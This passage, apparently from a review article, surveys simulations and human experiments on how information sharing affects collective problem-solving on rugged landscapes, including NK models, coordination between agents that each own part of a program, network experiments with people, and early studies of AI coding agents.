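A group can have both advantages if its members collaborate first and copy later. Akçakır and colleagues gave groups ten rounds and varied how many they spent collaborating before they switched to copying. With at least one round of collaboration, the full network beat the line on both measures. Late copying does little harm because the agents have mostly stopped finding improvements by then. In a full network, a single round of copying also gives everyone the best solution. In the line, a long period of collaboration left too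 few rounds for that solution to reach everyone.

The comparison with isolated agents isn't quite fair, though. In the full network, a collaborating agent compares about 23 cells per turn and an isolated agent about nine, and the model has no penalty for the extra comparisons. When Akçakır and colleagues limited how many contacts an agent could consult at a time, collaboration brought smaller gains, although the networks' ranking still reversed. For AI agents, both the advice and the tests needed to check it would have to count towards the budget.

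In Fontanari's model, moderate imitation did better than the baseline of isolated agents, though that baseline was weak, and copying one choice at a time could produce strings that nobody had held before. Akçakır and colleagues therefore generalize too far when they also suggest that in earlier models based on copying, a group never does better than its members would alone.

### Adopting parts and testing them first

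Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, simulated partial copying among 100 firms for 400 rounds on NK landscapes with N = 48 and five values of K from 4 to 46. Each firm first improved its own string one choice at a time, and looked at what other firms were doing only once it reached a local optimum.

In one condition, a stuck firm looked at ten fixed contacts and copied a random part of the best contact's string, without checking whether that part would help. In another, it drew on a shared repertoire of templates, each of which fixed some choices and left the rest open. In every round, the program took the ten highest-scoring distinct strings and recorded the choices that each possible subgroup had in common. For example, two firms at 011010 and 000111 agree only on the first and fifth choices, so their template sets the first to 0 and the fifth to 1. The repertoire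 held up to 100 templates but no scores for them. A stuck firm tried up to ten templates on its own string and adopted the best.

Almirall and Tucci measured variety as the share of firms with distinct strings. Between rounds 200 and 400, this share fell from 0.980 to 0.839 when firms copied the best peer, and from 0.975 to 0.915 with the repertoire. Nearly all the strings remained distinct among firms that searched alone. The best solutions found by copying and with the repertoire were about equally good at round 200, but by round 400 the firms with the repertoire had found a better one.

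This comparison changes several features at once. The firms with the repertoire drew on many leaders instead of one peer, received parts that recurred among those leaders instead of random ones, and tested the parts before adopting them. Almirall and Tucci acknowledge that any of these differences could have preserved variety.

In their companion paper, *From Individual to Social Imitation*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) varied where a firm gets a part separately from whether it tests the part. They ran simulations of 200 rounds with N between 32 and 96, and rescaled the scores so that 0 was the estimated minimum of each landscape and 1 the estimated maximum. Firms that adopted templates from the repertoire without testing them did no better than firms that copied parts of a peer without testing them. The best results of the two groups differed by at most 0.005, which is within the margin of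 error.

The immediate benefit came from testing parts, regardless of their source. At the highest K, firms that tested different parts of a single peer's string before adopting one improved the best result by 0.023 to 0.031, compared with copying untested parts. Firms that tested templates from the repertoire gained about as much, 0.022 to 0.028.

The repertoire became more useful on larger problems because a single peer soon ran out of new parts. A single peer supplied only about three distinct candidates, while the repertoire supplied 27 to 41. Testing parts taken directly from peers was the best rule at 31 percent of the values of K when N = 32, and at 6 to 8 percent for the larger sizes.

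Copying a peer's whole string made the population collapse towards one solution and worsened the best result, as the prediction suggests. Copying without testing worked best when firms copied only 10 to 20 percent of the peer's choices. At that level or slightly above it, copying raised the best result well above that of isolated firms, by roughly 0.03 to 0.05 at the highest K. Akçakır and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their agents copied whole solutions from the first round. Almirall and Tucci's firms copied only when they were stuck, so copying could not interrupt a promising climb like B's from 001.

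The isolated firms in these simulations are a weak baseline, because they stop at the first peak they reach and leave the rest of their budget unused. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci moved stuck firms by random jumps, as often and as far as the repertoire would have moved them. The random jumps alone raised the mean score by 0.0048 over isolated search, and tested templates added another 0.0210. So almost a fifth of the total gain came from leaving the peak, which an agent could do without any peers.

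The benefit of testing also depends on how accurate the tests are. In most of the simulations, a test showed exactly how a part would change the firm's score, and the firm gave up nothing to run it. When Almirall and Tucci replaced this test with a signal that had a correlation of 0.5 with the true effect, the gain over untested copying fell from 0.029 to 0.015. With an uninformative signal, the gain almost disappeared. An AI agent that can run a quick and reliable test suite is close to the conditions in most of the simulations. An agent that needs a day of training for each test may have to judge a peer's idea by reading about it.

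Variety alone is a poor measure because it can rise while the best result falls. Almirall and Tucci forced stuck firms to adopt the template that the most leaders shared, whether or not it suited them, without the safeguard in Barkoczi and Galesic's version of conformity. The best result fell by 0.0099, but every firm had a distinct string, compared with 92 percent when firms chose for themselves. This happened because the template fitted each firm badly in a different way, so each made different repairs.

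### Partly isolated subgroups

A group can also restrict who sees whom, so that most exchange stays within small teams. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, simulated an organisation whose members held 100 beliefs about the world, in blocks of five. A block earned points only if all five beliefs were right. For each belief, a member had a 0.3 probability of adopting the majority view among contacts who scored higher than it did. This rule combines copying successful peers with conformity, and it can produce a set of beliefs that nobody held before.

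Each member started with six contacts in its own subgroup, and Fang and colleagues replaced some of these links with random ones across the organisation. Final scores were highest when about 10 percent of the links were random. With more random links, members learned faster but had lower final scores, because their beliefs became alike too soon. With almost no links between subgroups, beliefs stayed varied for a long time, but the organisation couldn't combine what different subgroups knew, and its scores were low. When everyone was linked to everyone else, the average final score was 36.7 out of 100, far below the scores in these sparser networks.

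Completely isolated subgroups ended near zero, but this is weak evidence about isolated AI agents. Members of the organisation could only learn from each other and had no way to test an idea alone. A random set of five beliefs is entirely right one time in 243, so the average starting score was about 0.4, and members of a small subgroup had almost nothing useful to learn from each other. Without individual search, early agreement also does more harm, because a correct belief that everyone has dropped can never return.

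The finding about partial isolation doesn't seem to depend on one setting. In the published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), moderate linking between subgroups gave the highest final performance across a wide range of problem complexity, environmental change and staff turnover. The finding also agrees with Reia and colleagues' simulations on NK landscapes, in which the best of four networks had fairly separate clusters. For AI agents, the equivalent would be several teams, each with its own forum, that occasionally pass a result to another team.

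### Which rule would an AI agent follow?

An AI agent with access to its peers' work could follow any of these rules. It could open the top entry on a leaderboard and continue from that code, which is best-peer copying. It could try a method that four other agents have reported success with. It could post its own program and ask others what they would change, or take one function from a peer's program and run the tests before keeping it. Even if its instructions recommend one of these rules, it might do something else.

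*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) notes, in a review of this research, that the same network can help or hinder depending on how agents use social information. *From Solo to Social Learning* describes using peers' discoveries well as a distinct capability and proposes research on training agents to balance it with their own exploration.

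The alternatives to best-peer copying also work less well when the agents are alike from the start, which is likely if they run on one base model. If most of them begin with the same idea, it is the most common solution before anyone has searched, so its popularity is not evidence that agents discovered it independently. Asking for advice helps only if the other agent would suggest something different. In Akçakır and colleagues' model, 16 agents with the same skill would together see no more cells than one of them alone. Almirall and Tucci measured a similar effect with templates. Being able to compare ten templates instead of one improved the best result by 0.0091 when firms started out very different, but by only 0.0004 when they started out nearly identical.

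We can't learn from these simulations which rule a language model follows when it reads a peer's output, because the programmers chose the rule. Scores alone might not reveal it either. After 200 rounds, Almirall and Tucci's simulated firms had found equally good solutions whether they copied a peer or tested templates, and the results differed only later. Identifying the rule would require a log of what each agent read, what it changed afterwards, and whether it tested the change before keeping it.

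## Simulations in which each agent controls part of the solution

In the copying models, an agent can take over a peer's whole solution. Agents that build one program together usually can't, because each writes a different part. If agent A writes the code that stores records and agent B the code that reads them, B can still imitate some of A's choices, but it now has a second reason to know them, which is that they affect which of its own options is best. (Knowing what A is doing also keeps B from duplicating A's work.)

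### Two agents and a data format

Suppose A and B can each use an old or a new data format, and the program's score depends on both choices:

| | B uses the old format | B uses the new format |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the old format | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A uses the new format | 0.40 | 0.90 |

When both agents use the old format, the program scores 0.60. It would score 0.90 if both switched, but only 0.40 if A switched alone and 0.20 if B did. Neither agent can raise the score by switching alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

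Agents benefit from telling each other their current choices while they are still choosing. If both pick a format at random without knowing the other's pick, the score averages 0.525. If A picks at random and tells B, B can match it, and the average rises to 0.75.

Once both agents use the old format, the same information keeps them stuck by giving each a good reason to stay with it. The information can even do harm if both agents act on it at the same moment. When A has the old format and B the new one, each can see that switching would produce a match. If both switch, they swap formats and still don't match, and two copies of one model that follow the same rule might keep swapping.

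To leave the old format, the agents need a shared plan, such as switching together. The plan works only if each expects the other to carry it out. On average, B gains from switching only if there is more than a 44 percent chance that A will switch too. A loses less by switching alone, so its threshold is 22 percent. A could remove the doubt by making both edits in a separate copy of the code and showing B the score.

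On a larger problem, finding the plan is harder than agreeing on it. If two agents each control ten yes-or-no choices, there are (2¹⁰ − 1)², or about a million, ways for both to change something at once. The agents can't test them all, so they need some idea of which choices belong together.

### Coupled landscapes

A and B share one score, but agents may also have scores of their own. Kauffman and Johnsen studied this case in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos* (1991), using what became known as the NKC model. Each species has N traits and its own fitness. Each trait's contribution to that fitness depends on the trait itself, on K other traits of the same species, and on C traits of each interacting species. The species take turns trying one random change, and each keeps its change if its own fitness rises, regardless of the effect on the others. The process stops at a Nash equilibrium, where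 no species can gain from a single change while the others stay as they are.

With two species, a change in one also redraws an average of C of its partner's N fitness contributions. The new contributions average 0.50, so a partner whose fitness is well above 0.50 loses fitness on average. For example, if N = 24 and the partner's fitness is 0.70, it drops to about 0.69 on average when C = 1, but to about 0.53 when C = 20, losing most of its gain above 0.50.

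Kauffman and Johnsen compared 300 pairs of species at each of several settings of K and C. When K was larger than C, the pairs soon reached an equilibrium. When K was smaller, they kept disrupting each other for a very long time, and the larger C was, the lower their fitness during that period. In another version, where each species always made its best single change, pairs with K below C often cycled, much as A and B would if they kept trading formats.

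With C = 20, while the pair was still moving, a species did better if its own K was high, and also if its partner's K was high. This is probably because a species on a rugged landscape soon runs out of improvements and stops moving, so its partner can adapt to something stable. With C = 1, species with low K, whose peaks are higher, did better. Although agents that stop early harm the group in the copying models, an agent that settles for a decent version of its part may help the others when the work is strongly coupled.

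Changing many traits at once was also less useful here than it might be to an agent working alone. With C = 1, fitness was highest when a species changed two or four traits at a time, and the best number to change generally fell as C rose.

None of these species copies another, and each always responds to the others' current traits. So a group whose members have up-to-date information and don't copy each other can still stop improving at a point that a joint change would improve.

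### Patches

Kauffman, Macready and Dickinson (1994), in *Divide to Coordinate*, later applied the same idea to a single problem with one overall score. They split the problem into parts, or patches, and let each patch improve its own contributions without regard to the rest. They found that this could beat a search that always aimed to improve the whole.

The data format example shows how selfish agents can improve the whole program. Suppose the program's score is the mean of one score for A's part and one for B's, and both parts score 0.60 on the old format. If A alone switches, its own part rises to 0.70 while B's falls to 0.10. A will reject the switch if it cares about the whole program, because the mean falls to 0.40, but will accept it if it cares only about its own part. B then does better by switching too, which brings both parts to 0.90, and the agents have escaped the old format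 without a plan. But if the new format had suited B badly, A's switch would have left the program worse off, and A would have had no reason to undo it.

*Exploring modularity and hierarchy in the NK-landscape* (Campbell, Feeney and colleagues, 2008) repeated the experiment on a lattice of 120 by 120 yes-or-no choices, each depending on its K nearest neighbours. In each step, the program picked one choice at random and changed it if that improved the score of its patch. Lower scores are better, and a random string averages 0.50. The table gives the results for some of the patch sizes, averaged over three landscapes.

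| K | 1 × 1 | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 | Whole lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.409 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.285 |
| 8 | 0.456 | 0.301 | 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| 12 | 0.472 | 0.327 | 0.307 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| 24 | 0.485 | 0.410 | 0.357 | 0.339 | 0.344 |

Patches helped only on the more rugged landscapes, and only slightly. With K = 12, searching the whole lattice improved the score by 0.185 over a random string, and the best patch size added another 0.008. Patches that were too small reduced the improvement by far more than 0.008. If each choice is optimised separately, nearly every change disrupts neighbouring choices, and the lattice hardly improves.

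Kauffman also suggested that patches in constant communication might miss the best solutions, according to Leonardo's *At Home in The Universe*, a review of Kauffman's book of the same name. This would be a second way for communication to do harm, and it doesn't involve copying. If every patch reacts immediately to every change in neighboring patches, the patches may overcorrect, as A and B do when both switch.

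### Dividing control for a time

Selfish parts can leave a local optimum, but they may also stop at a point where one part keeps a small gain that costs another part more. An organisation could therefore divide control first and unite it later. Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003), in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, tested this on simulated firms whose environment had just changed, so that they had to find new sets of choices. They compared three kinds of firm:

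- A centralized firm made every decision for the firm as a whole. Chanda (2021), in *An Algorithm to Effect Prompt Termination of Myopic Local Search*, gives the rule as changing one random choice per step and keeping the change if the whole string scores higher.
- A decentralized firm had two divisions that decided independently.
- A temporarily decentralized firm began with two divisions and later reintegrated them.

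When interactions among the choices were widespread, neither the centralized nor the permanently decentralized firm did well. A temporarily divided firm performed best in the long run, though it performed worse than the centralized firm at first. The best period of division tended to be longer when there were more interactions within and between the divisions.

Siggelkow and Levinthal also found that temporary division can help when a problem separates cleanly into modules. The firm does better if its divisions cut across the modules for a while, which creates dependencies between divisions that the problem doesn't require. This worked particularly when each module was complex in itself. A division that controls a whole complex module can get stuck on one of the module's local optima. When divisions share the module, changes by one may dislodge another from such an optimum.

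Campbell and colleagues' smallest lattice had 16 choices, and they started a search from each of its 65,536 strings on ten landscapes. Searching the whole lattice improved the score by 0.191 on average, while searching in four permanent patches improved it by only 0.134. Starting with the four patches and then searching the whole lattice improved it by 0.200, and merging the patches in two stages improved it by 0.208. The ranking was the same on all ten landscapes. However, the searches in stages took more steps, and a fair comparison would let the undivided search use the extra steps for a fresh start. On modular networks of 900 choices, they found only small differences that were not consistently significant.

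Dividing a problem among agents without reintegrating the parts has tended to work poorly when the parts depend strongly on each other. Marengo and Dosi, in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, conclude from their model that in such cases a decentralized structure is very unlikely ever to produce the best solution.

### The pattern of interactions

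How often a team gets stuck depends on both the number of interactions between choices and which choices affect which. In *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007) kept the number of interactions fixed and varied only their pattern. With 12 choices and 24 interactions, equivalent to K = 2, the landscapes averaged 10.7 peaks when the interactions were placed at random, 3.4 in the pattern with the fewest peaks and 129.0 in the pattern with the most.

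The pattern with 3.4 peaks is centralized. Two choices affect all the others, a third affects two others, and the remaining nine affect only their own contributions. Once the first three are fixed, an agent can choose the better value for each of the other nine separately. The first three can be fixed in 2³ = 8 ways, so the landscape has at most eight peaks.

Reversing every interaction gives the pattern with 129 peaks. Two contributions then depend on all 12 choices, and nine depend only on their own choice. Those nine form a smooth hill with a single peak. But changing any choice also gives the first two contributions new random values, which covers the hill with small bumps. Rivkin and Siggelkow compare the result to the surface of a golf ball. Only 3.3 percent of searchers that changed one choice at a time reached the global optimum, compared with 56.4 percent in the centralized pattern.

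The local peaks lower the final score less than you would expect from their number. Searchers that could change two choices at once ended higher than those that could not, by 0.068 of the optimum's score in the pattern with 129 peaks and by 0.023 in the centralized one. These two patterns are also extremes. Rivkin and Siggelkow found an average of 61 peaks for the actual dependencies in a car brake system's design, compared with 53 for a random pattern with about as many interactions.

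The centralized pattern suggests that a team of agents should first settle the few influential choices together, such as the data format, and then work separately. The reverse pattern allows no such order, because any agent's edit can disrupt the sensitive parts.

Rivkin and Siggelkow also divided the 12 choices between two managers. In a decentralized firm, each manager made the change that was best for their own half, assuming the other half would stay the same. In a hierarchical firm, the managers sent proposals to a chief executive, who adopted the combination that was best for the whole firm or kept things as they were. A coding team that merges an edit only when the full program scores higher works roughly like the hierarchical firm.

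With a random pattern and K = 2, the hierarchical firm finished ahead by 0.007 of the optimum's score, but in the pattern with 129 peaks, the decentralized firm finished ahead by 0.032. The chief executive never accepts even a temporary loss, so he would have rejected A's lone switch to the new format. Refusing all losses is sensible when there are few peaks to get stuck on. When the choices fell into separate blocks of three, so that neither half affected the other, the two firms differed by less than 0.001.

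Siggelkow and Rivkin (2006), in *When exploration backfires*, found that giving lower-level managers more options to try can reduce a firm's overall exploration and lower its performance in just those environments that call for a broad search.

### Where the copying prediction applies

When a team has only one solution, copying cannot reduce the variety of solutions. The similarity of the agents' choices would be a poor measure of premature convergence, because the agents' code differs by design but must still share some conventions.

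Agents that produce a mediocre final program may have stopped at a Nash equilibrium that they would also have reached with less communication, so the result doesn't show that they shared too much. Sharing more might even help, if they shared plans for joint changes. Comparing them with agents that work in isolation can't settle whether they shared too much, because B's code has to work with A's even if B never sees A's code. It would be more informative to give one agent control of the whole program with the same total budget, or to compare teams that report only their current choices with teams that also propose joint changes.

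Temporary division lowers performance early and raises it later, mainly on problems with many interactions. This parallels one part of the prediction, the effect of slow copying in Lazer and Friedman's model. The prediction about copying applies again when several teams each build a complete program and can see one another's scores.

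## Experiments with human groups

Like simulated agents, people in group experiments can hold complete solutions, see each other's scores and copy what they see. But they decide for themselves when and how closely to copy, so these experiments test whether the prediction holds for ordinary human behaviour. The results conflict. Groups did better with fast sharing in one experiment and with slow sharing in another. In a third, they did well when they saw each other's work only every third round.

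### A search for oil

In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for oil. In each of 15 rounds, every player chose a spot and earned points according to a hidden payoff surface with one highest peak and some lower ones. Players could see where three others had drilled in earlier rounds and how many points those spots had earned.

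Mason and Watts arranged the players in eight different networks. Every player had three neighbours, so each network had 24 links, but the average path length ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. Groups in networks with shorter paths earned more points, even though the surface had features that should have favoured networks that spread information slowly. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* reanalysed 232 of the games and found an effect in the same direction, though eight networks are too few to be sure of it.

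Sharing also beat independent search on average, because good locations could spread through the group. But copying can raise the mean without improving the best result, so the higher average alone doesn't show that sharing helped groups find better locations.

The shape of the networks can't explain why people and simulated agents differed. Reia and colleagues' simulations used networks with the same numbers of members and links as Mason and Watts's experiment, and the networks with the shortest paths did worst. So the difference must come from the task, from how people behaved, or from how Mason and Watts measured success.

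The task is more forgiving than an NK landscape in one respect. A player can drill anywhere on the map in the next round, so a lower peak doesn't trap players the way 110 does on the three-choice landscape. The hard part is finding the highest peak in a large area, and reports from other players help with that. If nearby spots have similar payoffs, a player can also drill next to a neighbour's discovery, get most of its value and still test a new spot, whereas an agent that copies a string exactly tests nothing new in that round.

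Mason and Watts attribute their result to how individual players chose between exploring and exploiting. These choices depended on the network, strategic considerations, and how much higher the best peak was than the others. *Collaborative Spatial Learning* describes their explanation as partial and noisy copying, which kept enough variety in the group for the fast spread of information to remain useful. Boroomand and Smaldino's simulations fit this account, since in them the full network could beat the line when copying was very noisy. Conformity is another possible explanation, because Barkoczi and Galesic found that it also makes fast networks perform best.

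*Individual vs. Group Success in Social Networks*, a talk by Mason (2011) on a game of this kind, described a social dilemma. A player who explores risks a poor payoff this round, and in the next round the neighbours can use whatever the player found. Each player therefore does better by copying, although the group would do better if its members explored. The copying models leave out this dilemma because their simulated agents explore whenever a rule requires it, whereas a person can wait for somebody else to explore.

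Mason and Watts also compared the total points that groups earned over all rounds, a measure that rewards early finds. Suppose an ordinary spot pays 40 points. A group that settles in round 3 on a peak worth 80 earns 1,040 points per player from then until round 15. If another group keeps looking and reaches a peak worth 100 in round 8, it earns only 1,000 points per player over the same rounds, although it ends with a better solution. Groups in a fast network could therefore earn more points even if the prediction about final solutions were correct.

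### Data scientists who could only improve

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, designed an experiment much closer to Lazer and Friedman's model. They asked 180 people with training in statistics to choose which variables to include in a predictive model, such as one that forecast a company's weekly sales. In most trials there were 14 variables, so a solution was a row of 14 yes-or-no choices, as on an NK landscape, and there were 16,384 possible solutions.

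Brackbill and Centola made the problems rugged by increasing the correlations between variables, so that the value of adding a variable to a model depended on which others the model already contained. They scored every possible model and found 9 to 16 local optima in each data set.

The competition lasted 15 rounds of one minute each. Each round, a participant could add or remove one variable, or copy a neighbour's whole solution if it was better. If a change lowered the score, the software undid it. Participants could earn up to $10, depending on the quality of their final solution, so a failed experiment in an early round only used up time.

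Each of the eight trials compared two groups that had the same problem and the same set of starting solutions. Groups had ten members in seven trials and 20 in the other. One group formed a full network, and the other formed a ring in which each person saw the two nearest people on each side. Brackbill and Centola give the ring's average path length as 1.67 for ten people and 2.89 for 20, compared with 1 in the full network. People in the full network saw only the four best solutions, so that everyone had about the same amount to read. This limit did not slow the spread of the best solution, which was always among the four.

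Ring groups did better than full networks in all eight trials, on both the best and the mean result. If the network made no difference, the same network would do better in all eight trials in only about 1 in 128 such experiments. On a scale where 0 is the groups' average starting score and 1 is the global optimum, the ring groups' best solution was 20 percent better on average. Only ring groups found the global optimum, in four of the trials.

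However, five of the eight trials used the same sales data with the variables in a new order. These five include all four trials in which a ring group found the optimum. The evidence for slow networks is consistent, but it comes from only three data sets.

The full network started faster, as the simulations predict. In the first round, 64 percent of its members copied the best solution available, and the group's mean score was then 69 percent better than the ring's. But by round 8, an average of 58 percent of the people in the ring had a better solution than anyone in the matching full network, and by the end 84 percent did.

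Although people in the ring had fewer good solutions to copy, they spent about the same share of their decisions on exploration as people in the other network. But they explored from more varied starting points and found 36 percent more distinct solutions.

This may be because people who hold the same model repeat each other's tests. If ten people each change one of the same model's 14 variables at random, they test only about seven different models, while ten people who start with different models can test up to ten. Statisticians who share ideas about which variable looks promising would probably repeat each other's tests even more often than if they chose at random.

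So the mechanism in Lazer and Friedman's simulation can also work when people make the decisions. But the software prevented much of what people might otherwise have done, such as changing several variables at once, copying half of a neighbour's model or accepting a temporary loss. Brackbill and Centola chose these restrictions to represent settings in which people must show steady improvement, and they suggest that departures from them explain the conflicting results in earlier research. They count a 2008 experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone among those that favoured slower networks. In additional simulations, they let agents sometimes move at random to worse solutions, and the ring still did better.

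Brackbill and Centola's experiment shows that slow sharing can beat fast sharing, but it had no isolated group, so it can't show whether either is better than no sharing.

### Sharing every third round

A group can also slow its sharing by taking breaks. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) tested this in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, using groups of three and a baseline in which participants worked in isolation. The task was to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map, a version of the travelling-salesman problem. The problem is rugged because changing one leg of a trip forces a change to at least one other.

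Everyone had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve their route. Participants with constant sharing saw the other two group members' latest routes and distances in every round after the first. Those with intermittent sharing saw them only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and isolated participants never saw them. Each participant earned 50 cents for every round in which they submitted a shortest route.

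In a second set of trials, the software also stored each person's own best route so far, which they could reload with one click. The table gives the results with and without this storage. A person is "close" in a round if 22 or 23 of the 25 legs are correct and nobody in the group has yet found the optimum.

| | Constant sharing | Intermittent sharing | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without storage** | | | |
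| Trials in which the group found the optimum | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Distinct routes per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Rounds in which a person was close | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Improvement rate when close | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| **With storage** | | | |
| Trials in which the group found the optimum | 39.1% | 39.3% | 38.1% |
| Rounds in which a person was close | 21.6% | 17.8% | 11.0% |
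| Improvement rate when close | 2.2% | 2.2% | 4.3% |

Without storage, constant sharing led groups to a significantly longer best route than three isolated people found, but a shorter mean route. Averaged over all members and rounds, the amount by which routes exceeded the shortest possible one was typically about 57 percent larger for the isolated people than for the groups that shared constantly. Akçakır and colleagues' simulated groups showed the same pattern when they copied whole solutions.

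With intermittent sharing, the mean route was about as good as with constant sharing, and the best route was about as good as in isolation. People found the optimum more often with intermittent sharing than in isolation (48.3 versus 44.1 percent), but the difference is not statistically significant.

The results for people who got close to the optimum help explain why constant sharing had a low success rate. Copying brought more people near the optimum, but they seldom improved once there. They had less left to learn from each other, and they tried fewer new routes.

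In the intermittent groups, even the person with the best route improved most in the rounds with sharing. Under the best-peer rule this couldn't happen, because the leader sees nothing worth copying. Bernstein and colleagues found that in those rounds the leaders made their routes more like the others'. After two rounds apart, a route that was worse overall could still contain several correct legs that the leader's route lacked, and the leader could borrow them. With constant sharing, the other routes contained fewer such legs.

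This is closer to the partial copying in Almirall and Tucci's simulations than to Lazer and Friedman's model. It also shows why more variety is not always better. The isolated groups tried about 11 percent more distinct routes than the intermittent groups, but their members could not use the good parts of each other's routes.

### Storing one's own best route

Storage reduced exploration, much as constant sharing did. The number of distinct routes fell by 25 percent with constant sharing, 29 percent with intermittent sharing and 20 percent in isolation, while the mean route improved in all three conditions. With storage, groups found the optimum in about 39 percent of trials in every condition, which was an increase for constant sharing and a decrease for the other two.

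People who have saved a good route tend to go back to it, just as people with a successful neighbour tend to adopt the neighbour's route. In both cases, they spend more rounds near a good solution and fewer on untested ones. When people could store routes, members of the intermittent groups also returned from their breaks with less varied routes, so the leader had less to borrow.

Part of the effect may come from the effort of repeating a route. People without storage could see their previous route in a small window, but to submit it again they had to click through the cities one by one within the 50 seconds. Some of the new routes may therefore have been mistakes, in which case the extra variety came partly from the same kind of noise that helped Boroomand and Smaldino's simulated agents.

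AI agents that write programs are usually like the people with storage, because they can save their best version and restore it exactly with almost no effort. Breaks in communication may therefore help these agents less than one would expect from the 48.3 percent figure, unless something also stops them from returning to the same version each time. Bernstein and colleagues' results don't settle this, because an agent may be more willing than a person to leave a saved solution and try something else.

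### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments had similar numbers of rounds but differed in nearly everything else.

| | Mason and Watts | Brackbill and Centola | Bernstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 16 | 10 or 20 | 3 |
| Solution | A spot on a map | A choice of variables | A route through 25 cities |
| Moves allowed | Any spot | One variable in or out | Any route |
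| Copying | Exact or approximate | Whole solutions only, if better | Whole routes or parts |
| Rounds | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| Reward | Points from every round | Quality of the final solution | Each round with an optimal route |
| Main comparison | Eight networks | Full network or ring | Constant, intermittent or no sharing |

The number of rounds by itself explains little of Mason and Watts's result. Brackbill and Centola's rings overtook the full networks well within 15 rounds, whereas the line in Lazer and Friedman's simulation overtook the full network only after about round 18. In one of Brackbill and Centola's trials, most members of the ring had surpassed the other group's best solution by round 5. With only 14 variables, people could climb to a peak in a few rounds, which left time for a better solution to travel around the ring.

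The copying rule and the reward are more likely explanations. Brackbill and Centola's software let people copy only whole solutions and move only one step at a time, the conditions under which simulated groups get stuck. They also rewarded only the final result. In the oil game, people could stay near a good spot without all drilling in the same place, and they earned points for finding it early. Because these features changed together, we can't tell from these experiments how much each one matters. Rerunning the oil game with a reward for only the last round would be a simple way to separate them.

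The effect of sharing may also depend on what people share. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave networks of 16 people a problem for which they had to gather information and propose theories. In more clustered networks, where a person's contacts are also in contact with each other, people gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. Measuring only the variety of facts a group had collected could therefore miss that its theories had become less varied.

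Brackbill and Centola's results support the prediction that faster sharing speeds early gains, reduces variety and lowers the eventual result, but only in comparisons between networks. Bernstein and colleagues tested sharing itself better, because they compared groups with equal numbers of people working alone for the same number of rounds. Constant sharing also reduced variety in their experiment, but it lowered only the best result. Mason and Watts also compared sharing with independent search and found that sharing led to higher average success. Their result for networks goes against the predicted late loss, though it is based on total points, which are a poor measure of what a group finally finds.

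None of the three experiments compared smooth problems with rugged ones, so they did not test whether the late loss appears only on rugged problems. Bernstein and colleagues expect the benefit of breaks to disappear on smooth problems, where exploration brings little reward. They expect the same on extremely rugged problems, where even similar solutions have unrelated scores, so a part that works well in one person's solution may be worthless in another's.

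## Single AI agents: rugged tasks and similar starting points

Sharing information can trap a group of AI agents only if their task has local optima and the agents would otherwise have searched different parts of the solution space. Researchers can check both conditions by studying agents that work alone.

### Measured landscapes

*Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) maps the landscapes that language models search when they write and rewrite algorithms. Programs have no fixed neighbours, unlike strings on an NK landscape, so the paper uses the search itself to draw a graph in which each algorithm is a point and each step from one to the next is a link. Across six tasks and six models, the landscapes were rugged with many peaks, particularly on combinatorial problems such as route planning. Good algorithms lay in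 dense clusters in the design of heuristics (rules of thumb for hard problems), but were sparse and scattered in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits some data.

The landscapes also differed between models. This makes sense if a model's rewrites determine which programs are neighbours, because a weak model may be stuck at a program that a stronger one can easily improve. Ruggedness then depends on both the task and the model, and current models may face smoother landscapes than early 2025 models did.

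Some tasks are much smoother than others for the same kind of search. *SAGE* (2026) compared pairs of prompts (the instructions given to a model) and measured how their difference in accuracy grew with their distance in meaning. On FiNER, a financial labelling task, accuracy stayed correlated over distances about 3.6 times as large as on two other tasks. If the NK prediction is right, sharing information should cause smaller late losses on FiNER.

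### Independent runs that stop at different scores

Another sign of a rugged task is that identical agents level off at different scores. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran one coding agent eight times on a programming problem called p171. The runs used the same model and started with an empty folder, but their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. The gaps stayed wide even with much more computing.

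The runs also pursued different ideas. Cai and colleagues had a language model judge which of two programs was closer in approach to a third, and used many such judgements to map the programs. Each run's programs mostly stayed in one region of the map, or "idea basin", and the eight runs on p171 fell into five basins. So agents with the same base model and the same start can still diverge by chance.

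On a task of packing shapes, no run left its region. After the first quarter of the budget, no run moved more than 4.4 times the typical step between two submissions. These agents searched much like the simulated climbers on NK landscapes, although they could have rewritten the whole program at once.

An agent may plateau because its chat history keeps leading it back to the same idea, even if it hasn't reached a local optimum. Cai and colleagues' fork-and-flush method removes that history. Four agents start from nothing, each with about 6 percent of the total budget, and the one with the highest score continues alone as the leader. At one third and two thirds of the budget, four new agents receive a copy of the leader's files but start with an empty chat. After each has used another 6 percent, the best one becomes the new leader and the others stop.

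Cai and colleagues tried this on 13 tasks, including job scheduling, codebreaking and locating the source of groundwater pollution. Each run had a budget of roughly $60 to $1,000, and some lasted more than four days. The table gives mean scores, rescaled within each task to range from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues tested the two halves of the method separately on only 11 of the tasks.

| | 13 tasks | 11 tasks |
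|---|---|---|
| One agent with the whole budget | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four isolated agents | 0.54 | – |
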